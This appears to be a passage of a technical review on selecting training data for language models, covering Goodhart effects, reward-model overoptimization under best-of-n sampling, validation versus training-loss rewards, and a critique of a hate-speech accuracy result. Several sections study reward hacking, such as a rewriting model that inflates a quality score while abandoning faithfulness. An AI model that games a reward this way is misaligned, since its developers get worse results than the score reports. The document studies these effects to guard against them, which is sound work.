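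When some candidates' scores are noisier than others, selecting the top scores favors the candidates with noisier scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision-maker who has unbiased estimates of quality for two groups but doesn't know that the estimates for one group are noisier. Suppose the groups are the same size and have the same distribution of true value, with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 2 in the other. If the decision-maker keeps the top 5% of scores, about 95% of the selected candidates come from the noisier group, and the average true value of everyone selected is 0.88 above the average for all candidates.

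Shrinkage does change the ranking here, because the two groups need different factors. Multiplying the steady group's leads by 0.8 and the noisy group's by 0.2 reverses the selection, so that about 95% of the places go to the steady group and the gain rises to 1.58. The same problem could arise when a data selector compares subsets of different sizes, since scores from small subsets tend to vary more between seeds.

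A score biased toward a feature over-selects documents with that feature. Suppose a score is exact except that it adds two standard deviations to the 10% of documents written in a formal style, which are no better than the rest. Formal documents then make up 19% of the selection at a 50% budget and 79% at a 5% budget. At the 5% budget, the average gain is 1.32 standard deviations, compared with 2.06 for an unbiased score.

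Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found a similar pattern in real training data. Gao filtered web text with a simple classifier trained to tell ordinary web pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages of higher average quality. The filter was applied at six levels of strictness, which discarded from 41% to 93% of documents. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text, 40 gigabytes, from each level. Average accuracy over 13 tasks first rose with stricter filtering and then fell.

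Gao suspected that strict filtering selected text that looked like OpenWebText2 instead of good text in general. A second classifier, which recognized text resembling books, provided some support for this. The share of book-like documents stayed about level until the filter discarded roughly 60% of the data, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts also became rarer. In the invented example, the favored feature was useless but harmless, so stricter selection would still raise the average value, but more slowly. A fall in accuracy must have another cause, and the loss of whole kinds of text is a plausible one.

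*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fall is not universal. The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered by similar classifiers, each built with a different collection as its example of high-quality text. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. However, a classifier built on mathematical web pages lowered accuracy at the strictest settings, perhaps because the text became too specialized. Strict filtering also often made the models worse at predicting the high-quality collection itself, so whether a filter is too strict depends on what the model is for.

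Heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are much more common than under the bell curve, can erase the gain. As a crude example, suppose one score in a hundred is extremely high for reasons unrelated to value, and all other scores are exact. At a 5% budget, items with these extreme scores fill a fifth of the places, and the gain falls from 2.06 to about 1.72. At a 1% budget, they fill every place and the gain is zero. Stricter selection therefore makes the result worse even though the error is independent of value, which cannot happen with Gaussian noise.

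*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for a selector that keeps every candidate scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the kept candidates falls back to the average of the whole pool, because a candidate with a huge score is most likely an ordinary one with a huge error. If extreme errors are instead as rare as in a normal distribution, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the kept candidates grows without limit.

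Whether reward errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that grade answers. One model's scores for text written by a language model were approximately Gaussian, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. These results may not apply to models that predict the value of training data. The theorems also assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate. Failed training runs can cause extreme errors in a measured reward. These errors usually make the score too low, so they may cause the selector to miss a good candidate but are unlikely to make it pick a terrible one.

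### Optimizing past the peak

The best-known evidence that a learned reward can be over-optimized comes from reward models that grade answers. Measuring the true quality of many thousands of answers would have taken a lot of human judgment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

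They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n they fitted the gold reward with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The quantity under the square root is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original one. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold reward began to fall only after more optimization.

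The breeder's equation accounts for the first part of the curve. The expected maximum of n Gaussian draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so the gain from selection under independent Gaussian noise should rise about in proportion to d and never fall. Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula as above and conclude that regressional Goodhart of this kind cannot explain the decline. The decline in the 2021 experiment on filtered text was attributed to regressional Goodhart, and that explanation now looks incomplete.

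The explanation they favor is "extremal Goodhart", in which optimization reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores without limit, and strong optimization will then produce answers that are far too long. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it separately from other possible causes, such as heavy-tailed error.

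*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions that best-of-n meets, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger. The true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. A single turning point makes the best amount of optimization easier to find for anyone who can measure the true reward at several settings.

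The selection method also causes part of the decline. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-n is optimal by one standard criterion if n is well chosen, but it is still vulnerable to reward hacking. The paper gives a modified version that limits how far the selected answers can stray from the original distribution, and this version's performance does not get worse as n grows.

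Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model led to better gold rewards, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the reward model has learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

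The derivation treats the answers as Gaussian draws and works out how good a draw one can pick using M comparisons. A selector that has compared few candidates can't identify an exceptional one, however hard it optimizes. K should therefore grow in step with log M, since raising it faster brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied M from 600 to 300,000. With their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse. For the larger reward models, the square root of log M fit statistically significantly better than log M. Under either formula, each further gain requires multiplying the data. In the theoretical formula, increasing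 the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

These experiments select answers rather than training subsets. A learned reward model used to search for training subsets may have far fewer measurements to learn from, often dozens or hundreds, and the search can easily reach subsets unlike any that a proxy has trained on. Overoptimization would probably begin early in such a search, but how early can't be determined from the curves for answers.

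### A worst-case guarantee

There is a simple guarantee that needs no assumption about the distribution of errors. Let f(S) be the true value of a subset S and g(S) its predicted value, and suppose that the prediction is never off by more than ε for any subset the selector may choose. Let S* be the best subset and Ŝ the one with the highest prediction. Then

$$f(\hat S) \;\ge\; g(\hat S) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; g(S^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; f(S^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

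The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no subset has a higher prediction than Ŝ. The subset chosen by the prediction is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best possible choice.

*Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learned model that chooses which recorded data a vehicle's controller should use. It proves that if every prediction is within ε of the true value, the chosen subset is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The proof works for any predictor, including one that predicts the quality of a data mixture. The 2ε limit cannot be lowered, because if ε is 2 points, subsets worth 80 and 76 may both have a prediction of 78, and choosing the worse one loses 4 points.

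The smaller ε is, the more useful the rule is, but Li and colleagues leave the size of ε as an open empirical question. A low average error does not show that ε is small. The cluster-selection study had 635,376 possible sets of four clusters. A predictor could be exact on all of them except one poor set, which it overrates by 30 points. Its average error would be less than 0.0001 points, and a test on a few hundred random sets would almost certainly find no error. If the overrated set had the highest prediction, the selector would still choose it, and the loss could be close to 30 points.

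The proof also shows that the loss is at most the amount by which the predictor underrates the best subset plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Errors on the hundreds of thousands of other subsets have no effect unless one of them gets the highest predicted score. Accuracy on random subsets is therefore the wrong thing to test. It would be more informative to run the selector, measure the subsets it ranks highest, and compare those measurements with the predictions.

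Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that standard checks can fail badly. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could beat a random one. They then applied a published method that models each person's chance of employment in each city, optimizes the assignment against that model, and estimates the benefit from predicted outcomes. The method estimated gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero.

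They also prove that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate on held-out data, well calibrated and stable when refitted. Evaluating the choice with a second model fitted to separate data does not solve the problem, because the second model has different noise but can have the same bias. For example, both models may be too simple to represent the real pattern, or both may pull their estimates toward zero where data are scarce. Optimization shifts the decisions toward cases that were rare in the original data, where such biases can be much larger than average.

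The refugee program cannot send the same person to two cities and compare the results. A developer choosing training data can run a similar test by training the proxy on the chosen subset with new seeds and scoring it on examples not used in the selection. This check reveals the learned reward model's errors about that subset, but not errors in the measured reward itself.

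## Rewards from validation data and rewards from training data

The measured reward also has errors, which depend partly on the examples used to compute it. After training the proxy model on a candidate subset, a developer can test it on held-out validation examples or record its loss on the training examples. Training loss needs no held-out data and takes less time to compute, but it measures how well the proxy fits the subset, which may be only weakly related to how well the proxy would do on new examples.

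### Three rewards for one subset

Jha and colleagues tried both kinds of reward in their study of fine-tuning clusters. Let θ(s) be the proxy after training on selection s, V the validation examples, and L(X; θ) the average loss of model θ on examples X. The reward for adding cluster a, which gives the new selection s′, is one of the following:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \text{Acc}(V;\theta(s')) - \text{Acc}(V;\theta(s))$$

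$$R_{\text{val}} = f\big(L(V;\theta(s'))\big) - f\big(L(V;\theta(s))\big)$$

$$R_{\text{train}} = f\big(L(s';\theta(s'))\big) - f\big(L(s;\theta(s))\big)$$

As before, f(x) = 5 − 2 ln(2x). Both loss rewards come from training the proxy briefly on a small sample from each cluster, and they differ only in the examples used to compute the loss. The accuracy reward comes from training the proxy from scratch for many more steps.

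For a subset of four clusters, computing the accuracy reward took about 90 seconds, the validation-loss reward 5 seconds and the training-loss reward 2 seconds. At those rates, measuring 1,600 such subsets, as one of the study's methods did, would take 40 hours with the accuracy reward, a little over two hours with validation loss and under an hour with training loss.

### Why a low training loss can be a bad sign

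Jha and colleagues state two assumptions behind the training-loss reward: the same batches of data should be easy or hard for both the proxy and the target model, and a model with lower training loss should do better on the final task. The second assumption is reasonable for two models trained on the same data, but much weaker for two trained on different subsets, because their losses are then measured on different data.

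Suppose the shop from the earlier example has a cluster of short, nearly identical five-star reviews. A proxy can reach a very low loss on this cluster by learning to always answer "five stars". It can likewise reach a low loss on text that is easy, repetitive, or has only one label.

The effect of labels alone is easy to calculate. Imagine a proxy that ignores the reviews and learns only how common each label is in its subset. Its training loss is then the entropy of the labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

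| Labels in the subset | Training loss | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| Five, equally common | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| Two, in proportions 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| One, predicted with 99% confidence | 0.01 | 12.81 |

The proxy has learned nothing about reviews in any of these cases, yet the subset with one label gets by far the best score. The score also has no upper limit, since f keeps rising as the loss approaches zero.

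### What the logarithm does to errors

Jha and colleagues chose a logarithm to magnify small differences between subsets that already have low loss. It magnifies measurement errors too. If the measured loss is too high by δ when the real loss is x, the score is too low by

$$f(x) - f(x+\delta) = 2\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta}{x}\right) \approx \frac{2\delta}{x}$$

An error of 0.01 therefore moves the score by 0.02 when the loss is 1, but by 0.36 when the loss is 0.05.

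This does no harm when a developer only ranks complete subsets by their measured scores, because the subset with the lowest loss still has the highest score and the logarithm stretches real differences as much as errors. It does harm when a neural network learns from the scores by minimizing squared error, as the DQN and the learned reward models in the study do. An error 18 times as large counts more than 300 times as much when squared, so training may mostly fit the network to noise among the low-loss subsets.

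The logarithm would be a good choice if errors shrank in proportion to the loss, because a 1% error would then move the score by 0.02 at any loss. Jha and colleagues don't report how the errors change with the loss. The training-loss reward is more exposed to these errors than the validation-loss reward, because training loss can come close to zero on easy data, while validation loss on a varied set of reviews usually can't.

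### The comparison on GooglePlay

Jha and colleagues compared the three rewards on GooglePlay, a dataset of app reviews with five labels. They used CLIMB-Disc, a search guided by a learned reward model, and kept one sixteenth of the clusters. They also varied the size of the proxy, the kind of cluster, and how each subset was represented in the reward model's input. The input was either a binary mask marking which clusters are in the subset or the mean and variance of the clusters' centers. The table shows the target model's test accuracy in percent.

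| Clusters | Proxy | Description | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 125M | Mask | 65.5 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary | 125M | Mean and variance | 65.0 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary | 600M | Mask | 68.4 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary | 600M | Mean and variance | 62.6 | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| Single-label | 125M | Mask | 61.4 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Single-label | 125M | Mean and variance | 55.4 | 46.8 | 56.3 |

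The accuracy reward is best in four of the six configurations, and training loss is best in the other two. Training loss also beats validation loss in four of the six. This appears to conflict with the paper's claim that validation loss is "much better correlated with downstream performance" than training loss, though the paper gives no figure for either correlation. The claim could still be true, because a reward may rank subsets well overall but rank the top few poorly, and the search also depends on how well its learned reward model predicts the reward.

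The table is weak evidence that training loss is better. If the two loss rewards were equally good, training loss would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time. Each result seems to come from a single run, and the limited size of the test set alone gives each a standard error of about 0.7 points. With ordinary clusters, the two rewards perform about equally well, averaging 63.7% and 63.1%.

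The accuracy reward's lead over validation loss is more convincing because it appears in all six configurations, which would happen by chance one time in 64. But the accuracy reward also uses a proxy trained for longer. The table doesn't separate the two effects, so a validation-loss reward with equally long training might do just as well.

How the search describes a subset matters about as much as the reward. With ordinary clusters and validation loss, changing from the mask to the mean and variance lowers performance by 3.5 points with the small proxy and 6.2 with the large one. With training loss, the same change raises performance by 2.3 points with the small proxy and lowers it by 0.6 with the large one. Jha and colleagues suggest that the mean and variance contain little that helps predict validation-based rewards. One possible reason is that the variance measures how alike the selected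 texts are, which affects training loss directly, while validation loss may depend more on exactly which clusters are present, which an average obscures. The larger proxy helps only with the mask, and the smaller proxy gives better results under all three rewards when the search uses the mean and variance.

The single-label clusters should be the worst case for training loss, because the search can lower the loss by choosing eight clusters that all have the same label. Both training-loss results there are below the 58.3% of a random subset. But validation loss does even worse, so the advantage of choosing one label can't fully explain the poor results. The proxy may also train too briefly for its loss to fully reflect that advantage.

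The table also shows that one of the study's main claims depends on the choice of reward. On GooglePlay, the selected subset narrowly beats the full dataset, 68.4% to 68.1%, when the reward is accuracy. With validation loss, which the paper presents as its main reward, the same configuration scores 65.6%, below the full dataset. The reported time savings come from DQN with the smaller proxy, so they don't show that the 68.4% result was quick to obtain.

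### The 94% on MetaHate

The study's largest gain was on MetaHate, a hate speech dataset, where the target model reached 94.01% with CLIMB-Disc's subset, compared with 83.20% with the full dataset. Jha and colleagues attribute the gains over full data to the removal of noisy examples. But on MetaHate, the search chose almost only examples labeled "Not Hate Speech", and more than 90% of the validation set had the same label. The researchers thought this skew in the validation set had biased the selection.

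This suggests a simpler explanation for the score. A model trained almost entirely on "Not Hate Speech" examples may learn to give that answer for every post. Its accuracy would then equal the share of test posts with that label, so if 94% of them had it, the model would score 94%.

The dataset's label counts don't fit this explanation neatly. *MetaHate* (Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar, 2024) reports 1,226,202 posts, of which 973,057 (79.4%) are not hate speech. A model that labeled every post "not hate speech" would score about 79% on a random test sample from the whole dataset.

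The study probably used a smaller version, however. Several of the original collections require signed agreements, and Hugging Face's *MetaHate* page, on a website that hosts datasets and models, puts the freely available part at 1,101,165 posts. This is exactly the study's 1,051,165 training examples plus its 25,000 test examples and another 25,000, which would be a natural size for a validation set. The page doesn't give label shares for the smaller version, but the counts set a limit. Even if every one of the 125,037 missing posts were hate speech, the rest would be at most

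$$\frac{973{,}057}{1{,}101{,}165} = 88.4\%$$

not hate speech. A random sample of 25,000 would come within a few tenths of a point of the true share, so always giving the majority answer could not reach 94% on such a sample.

But the validation set's reported share of more than 90% also exceeds that limit, so the study's splits or labels must differ from the published dataset in a way the paper doesn't describe. If the test set was as skewed as the validation set, always giving the majority answer could account for the whole score.

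Two other results make this more likely. A variant of the search, which used a generative model to propose subsets, also scored exactly 94.01%. Two models that always give the same answer must have the same score, which would rarely happen if they classified the 25,000 posts by their content. The two searches might also have picked the same subset. The second result is that BERT, an older language model, reached 89% accuracy when Piot and colleagues trained it on 80% of the full dataset. It would be surprising if a model trained on hardly any hate speech did five points better, although the test sets may differ.

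The score of the model trained on the full dataset is hard to explain either way. If 94% of the test posts were not hate speech, the model scored almost 11 points lower than it would have by always answering "not hate speech". This could happen if hate speech was much more common in the training set than in the test set, so that the model predicted it too often.

The 94.01% probably reflects the label mix more than better training data, but this is an inference. Counting how often the model gives each answer would settle the question, and so would balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever the label mix.

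The validation reward worked as intended here, since the search did find subsets that scored well on the validation set. Using validation loss would not have prevented the problem either. With a 90% majority, a proxy that gives "Not Hate Speech" a probability of 90% for every post has a validation loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a proxy that gives each label 50%. That improvement raises the score by 1.5 points, and a proxy can achieve it without using the content of the posts. Training loss would also have favored subsets with a single label. If the MetaHate result is an effect of labels, it no longer supports the study's hypothesis that selection works best where rewards vary most, because the variation between subsets may have come from their label mix. MetaHate was the strongest example for that hypothesis.

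### Selecting by the validation gradient

A developer can also use validation data without training a proxy on each candidate. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, choose problems for reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts each problem several times and learns from which attempts were correct. Their method calculates a gradient G, the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise its expected accuracy on a small set of trusted validation problems. It also calculates a gradient g for each candidate training problem. A small training step of size η on the candidate changes validation accuracy by about

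$$\eta\, g \cdot G$$

They rank candidates by the cosine similarity between g and G, which ignores the gradients' lengths, and usually keep the top quarter. The model changes as it learns, so they repeat the ranking every ten training steps.

They prove that this kind of gradient points in the right direction, on average, when each answer is either right or wrong. They also give a counterexample with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, and with two attempts per group it keeps only which reward was larger, so the gradient can point in a somewhat wrong direction.

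Their hardest test replaced the rewards for half the training problems with coin tosses. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and tested it on mathematics competitions that the selector had not used. They compared their method with random selection, with choosing problems the model solves about half the time, and with LearnAlign, which uses agreement among the training problems' gradients and no validation data.

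| Selection method | Corrupted problems selected, step 0 | Corrupted problems selected, step 100 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gradient | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| Agreement among training gradients | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Pass rate near 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

The pass-rate rule fails because corrupted problems receive random rewards, so they pass about half the time and look like problems of ideal difficulty. Gradient-based selection is more reliable. Random rewards push the model's weights in random directions, which are unlikely to match the validation gradient. Selecting by agreement among training gradients helps a little at first, but by step 100 it picks almost as many corrupted problems as random selection does. Selecting by the validation gradient also gets worse at avoiding them, but it keeps a clear advantage.

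The second test had no false rewards, but only 12% of the training problems belonged to the target task, a number puzzle called Countdown. After 50 steps, selection with the validation gradient led to 34.0% test accuracy, compared with 28.2% for LearnAlign and 10.4% for random selection. LearnAlign's result is the best evidence here for a signal computed only from training data. It used no information about the target task, yet almost half of the problems it first selected were Countdown problems. Perhaps these puzzles are so similar that their gradients point in similar directions. If so, LearnAlign's preference for repetitive data helped because that data happened to come from the target task.

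The advantage was much smaller on ordinary web data. Averaged over five test sets, selection with the validation gradient scored 47.1%, while random selection and LearnAlign both scored 45.0%. A validation signal therefore seems most useful when the pool contains many false rewards or little relevant data. Yang and colleagues estimate that their method adds about 65% to training compute and LearnAlign about 50%, but they compare all methods at the same number of training steps.

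The scores are also noisy. In a separate check with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues scored the same candidates twice with different random seeds. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 attempts per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. If the errors in the two sets are independent and equally large, this correlation is the ρ² of the previous section, the share of the variance in scores that is real. Most of their training runs used only 16 attempts. The method still works, as expected from the breeder's equation when the candidates differ a lot.

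None of this helps if the validation problems represent the wrong task. Yang and colleagues warn that using a general knowledge test to select training problems for competition mathematics would favor the wrong ones. They did not test a mismatch that large, but they did use one mathematics competition to select training problems and then test on a harder competition. The model scored 18.3%, compared with 17.2% for random selection.

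### Correcting training loss with held-out examples

A training example may have a high loss because the model has something to learn from it or because its label is wrong. "Reducible loss" methods distinguish these cases by estimating how much the loss would fall if the model were also trained on a small, trusted holdout set. They score examples one at a time and don't require a training run for each candidate.

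The idea comes from a symmetry in Bayes' rule. Let D be the data the model has learned from, e a new example and H the holdout set. Then, if each answer depends only on its own input and on what the model has learned,

$$\log p(H \mid D, e) - \log p(H \mid D) = \log p(e \mid D, H) - \log p(e \mid D)$$

The left side is how much learning from the example would improve predictions on the holdout set, which is what the developer wants to know. The right side is how much learning from the holdout set would improve the prediction on the example. This is easier to estimate, because one extra model can serve for every candidate. Some invented numbers for the shop show how the correction works:

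| Review | Loss now | Loss with the holdout set | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear review of an unfamiliar product | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| A review with the wrong number of stars | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| A review like many the model has seen | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Selecting by reducible loss picks the useful review, whereas selecting by the highest training loss would pick the wrongly labelled one and selecting by the lowest would pick the familiar one.

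RHO-Loss (2022) estimates the middle column with a second model trained only on the holdout set. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second model. It puts the three holdout examples most similar to the candidate into the model's prompt and measures how much the candidate's loss falls. Examples with a larger fall get more weight in training.

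The new method and RHO-Loss gave nearly equal results. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were closer to the target answers, and the new method won 49.6% of comparisons on average over 24 combinations of model, dataset and training method. The new method added about 1.5% to the time for ordinary fine-tuning, while RHO-Loss added 10%. The new method won between 61% and 94% of comparisons against fine-tuning with equal weights.

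These last figures probably overstate the benefit of scoring, because Zhang and colleagues included the holdout examples in the training data in the main experiments. For one dataset, the test questions were about sports, and the only sports questions in the training data came from the holdout set. A method can do well on that test just by giving more weight to the holdout examples. A test on grade-school mathematics seems fairer. The researchers set aside 1,000 correct solutions as the holdout set and damaged the reasoning in 40% of the remaining training solutions. Weighted training on the damaged data performed nearly as well as ordinary training on the undamaged data.

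Weighting all the examples worked better than keeping only the best ones. The filtered models won 40% to 49% of comparisons with the weighted model, and a cutoff at the 75th percentile did better than a looser or a stricter one. Flaws in the holdout set also distort reducible loss, and Zhang and colleagues note that a noisy or unrepresentative set may lead to worse results on new data.

### When the optimizer can rewrite the data

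A reward that depends only on the candidate data is most dangerous when the optimizer can change that data. A program that rewrites text can produce whatever earns a high reward, while a selector is limited to the examples it has.

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a language model to rewrite web pages as pretraining data. Their main reward was the improvement in a quality score from DataMan, a model that rates text on 13 criteria such as coherence and focus. Three more rewards, for faithfulness, required the new text to keep the original's meaning and structure and be at most 25% longer. They then trained 400-million-parameter models on a mixture of original and rewritten text and averaged their scores on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

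| Rewriting model | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 19.0 |
| Prompt only, no reward training | 19.8 |
| Quality reward only | 19.5 |
| Quality and faithfulness rewards | 21.7 |

With only the quality reward, the DataMan score quickly rose to a high level while all three measures of faithfulness fell sharply. The resulting data was no better for training than text from the same model before any reward training. The 0.4-point gap between them is small and could be chance, but the higher quality score clearly did not bring the improvement it would have led one to expect. With all four rewards, quality and faithfulness improved together.

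Yu and Xiong also scored their rewritten text with a different quality classifier that was not part of the reward. Their text scored much higher than text from the other rewriting methods they compared. This makes it less likely that the gains came from quirks of DataMan, and the pretraining results are even stronger evidence against that explanation. Neither check requires validation data during optimization, but both use a measure that the optimizer could not exploit.

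### Using one validation set many times

Validation rewards have a version of this problem. A selector that scores hundreds of subsets on the same validation examples is subject to the winner's curse, which can get worse as the number of subsets increases.

Suppose there are K possible subsets, each of which produces one fixed proxy model, and n validation examples drawn at random from the target task. A standard result, which combines Hoeffding's inequality with a sum over all subsets, guarantees with 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within ε of the true one, where

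$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For the 635,376 sets of four clusters, ε is 13.1 points with 500 validation examples and 4.1 points with 5,000. The bound covers every possible set, so it holds however often the search reuses the validation examples, even if it uses earlier results to choose which sets to try next. The real errors should be smaller than this worst case because models trained on different subsets give many of the same answers.

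If the selector picked 5% of the individual examples in the study's smallest dataset instead of picking clusters, it could choose from far more subsets, and the same guarantee of 4.1 points would require around 5.7 million validation examples. Selecting clusters therefore also protects against overfitting. Neither the clusters nor the guarantee protects against a validation set with the wrong mix of labels, because the formula assumes that the validation examples come from the target task.

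Yang and colleagues also tried the extreme case of training on the validation set itself, using their mathematics problems. The model did better than with their selection method on the competition used for validation, but worse on the others. Using the validation problems only to choose training data was much safer. On Countdown, their method scored 33.8% on the validation problems and 34.0% on the test problems, with no sign of overfitting. Even ten validation problems were enough to reach 32.7% on the test set, but they only had to indicate a direction for a narrow task, and a broad task would probably need more.

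The cluster study reports accuracy on separate test examples, so reusing the validation set can lead to a worse subset but can't inflate that subset's reported accuracy. Jha and colleagues also used validation accuracy to choose which saved version of the target model to test, so validation data influenced both the subset and the final model.

### When each signal helps

A validation reward is the better choice when the developer has examples that resemble the final task in content and labels. A few dozen examples may be enough to indicate a direction for a narrow task, but comparing many subsets by accuracy takes thousands. If one label is much more common than the others, the developer should use balanced accuracy or give each label equal weight in the loss, and should always report the score obtained by giving the same answer every time. When the final task is unknown or likely to change,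 a validation reward can perform worse than random selection because it steers every choice toward the wrong target.

Training loss is safest as a reward when the candidates are alike in label mix, difficulty and repetition, because a lower loss is then more likely to reflect better learning. Clusters of similar texts rarely meet this condition. Training loss can still serve as a first screen that takes little compute, or as part of a reducible-loss score. Agreement among training gradients is another option when there is no validation data, but it works only if the useful examples have more in common with each other than the useless ones do.

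A less accurate reward can also be the better choice if it is faster to compute. Scoring 1,600 subsets with the accuracy reward takes 40 hours, enough time to score 28,800 with the validation-loss reward. If the noise is Gaussian, the best of 1,600 scores is expected to be 3.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 28,800 is expected to be 4.1 above. By the breeder's equation, the validation-loss reward is then expected to select a better subset if its correlation with true value is at least 82% of the accuracy reward's. For training loss, which is faster still, the threshold is about 78%. The cluster study reports none of these correlations. A developer could estimate them by training the target model on a few dozen random subsets, though the subset that a search picks may differ from random ones.

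## When the small model that measures the reward ranks data wrongly

A reward can rank data wrongly even when the validation examples are well chosen and the measurement is careful, because it is measured on the proxy model, not the target model. The two models differ in size, and often in training settings and amount of data. In the cluster study, the proxy trains on 64 examples from each selected cluster, about 4% of an average GooglePlay cluster and 0.4% of an average MetaHate cluster. It makes two passes over these examples, while the target model makes four passes over the full clusters, in batches half the size.

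Let m(S) be the measured reward of subset S, m̄(S) its average over many repeated measurements, and v(S) the subset's value for the target model, on the same scale. The error then has two parts:

$$m(S) - v(S) = \underbrace{m(S) - \bar m(S)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\bar m(S) - v(S)}_{\text{bias}}$$

Repeating the measurement shrinks only the first part.

### What extra runs can and cannot fix

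Suppose dataset A is one point better than dataset B for the target model, and a single proxy run has a standard deviation of one point. The table gives the chance that the proxy picks A, first with no bias and then with a bias of 1.5 points toward B.

| Runs per dataset | No bias | Bias of 1.5 points toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 4 | 92% | 24% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 8% |

When the bias is larger than the real difference, each extra run makes the wrong choice more likely.

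Real noise can also be less regular than this bell curve. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports fine-tuning RoBERTa-large repeatedly on 2,000 examples to detect false answers, changing only the random seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required accuracy, and several scored close to chance. If a proxy behaved like this, a selector that measured each subset once would wrongly reject about a fifth of the good ones. The median of five runs would be a failed score only about 6% of the time, so it is safer here than the average, which one failure can drag down.

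Sampling adds more error. If 20% of a cluster's reviews have one star, the share in a random sample of 64 has a standard error of five percentage points. This error is noise if the program draws a new sample for each measurement. In their main DQN runs, however, Jha and colleagues used the 64 examples furthest from the cluster's center to capture its spread. Repeated measurements then use the same unusual examples, so any error from those examples is bias. The furthest examples led to better selections than random ones in seven of 12 comparisons, which is no clear advantage.

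### A small change in settings can reverse the order

Wang and colleagues argue that developers usually compare datasets under the wrong conditions. A data team trains proxies on all the candidates with identical settings, for the sake of fairness. The team that trains the target model then tunes the settings to suit the chosen data. The dataset to look for is therefore the one that gives the lowest validation loss after tuning:

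$$D^* = \arg\min_{D}\ \min_{\lambda}\ \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta(D;\lambda))$$

Here λ stands for the training settings and θ(D; λ) for the target model trained on D with those settings.

To test how well proxies find this dataset, the researchers built 23 pretraining datasets, or "recipes". Ten were mixtures from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and three were existing web corpora. Six blended web text with higher and lower quality scores, and four were versions of the DCLM web corpus with stricter filters against repetition. The proxies had 70 or 125 million parameters, and the target models had 774 million or one billion. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the target model over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

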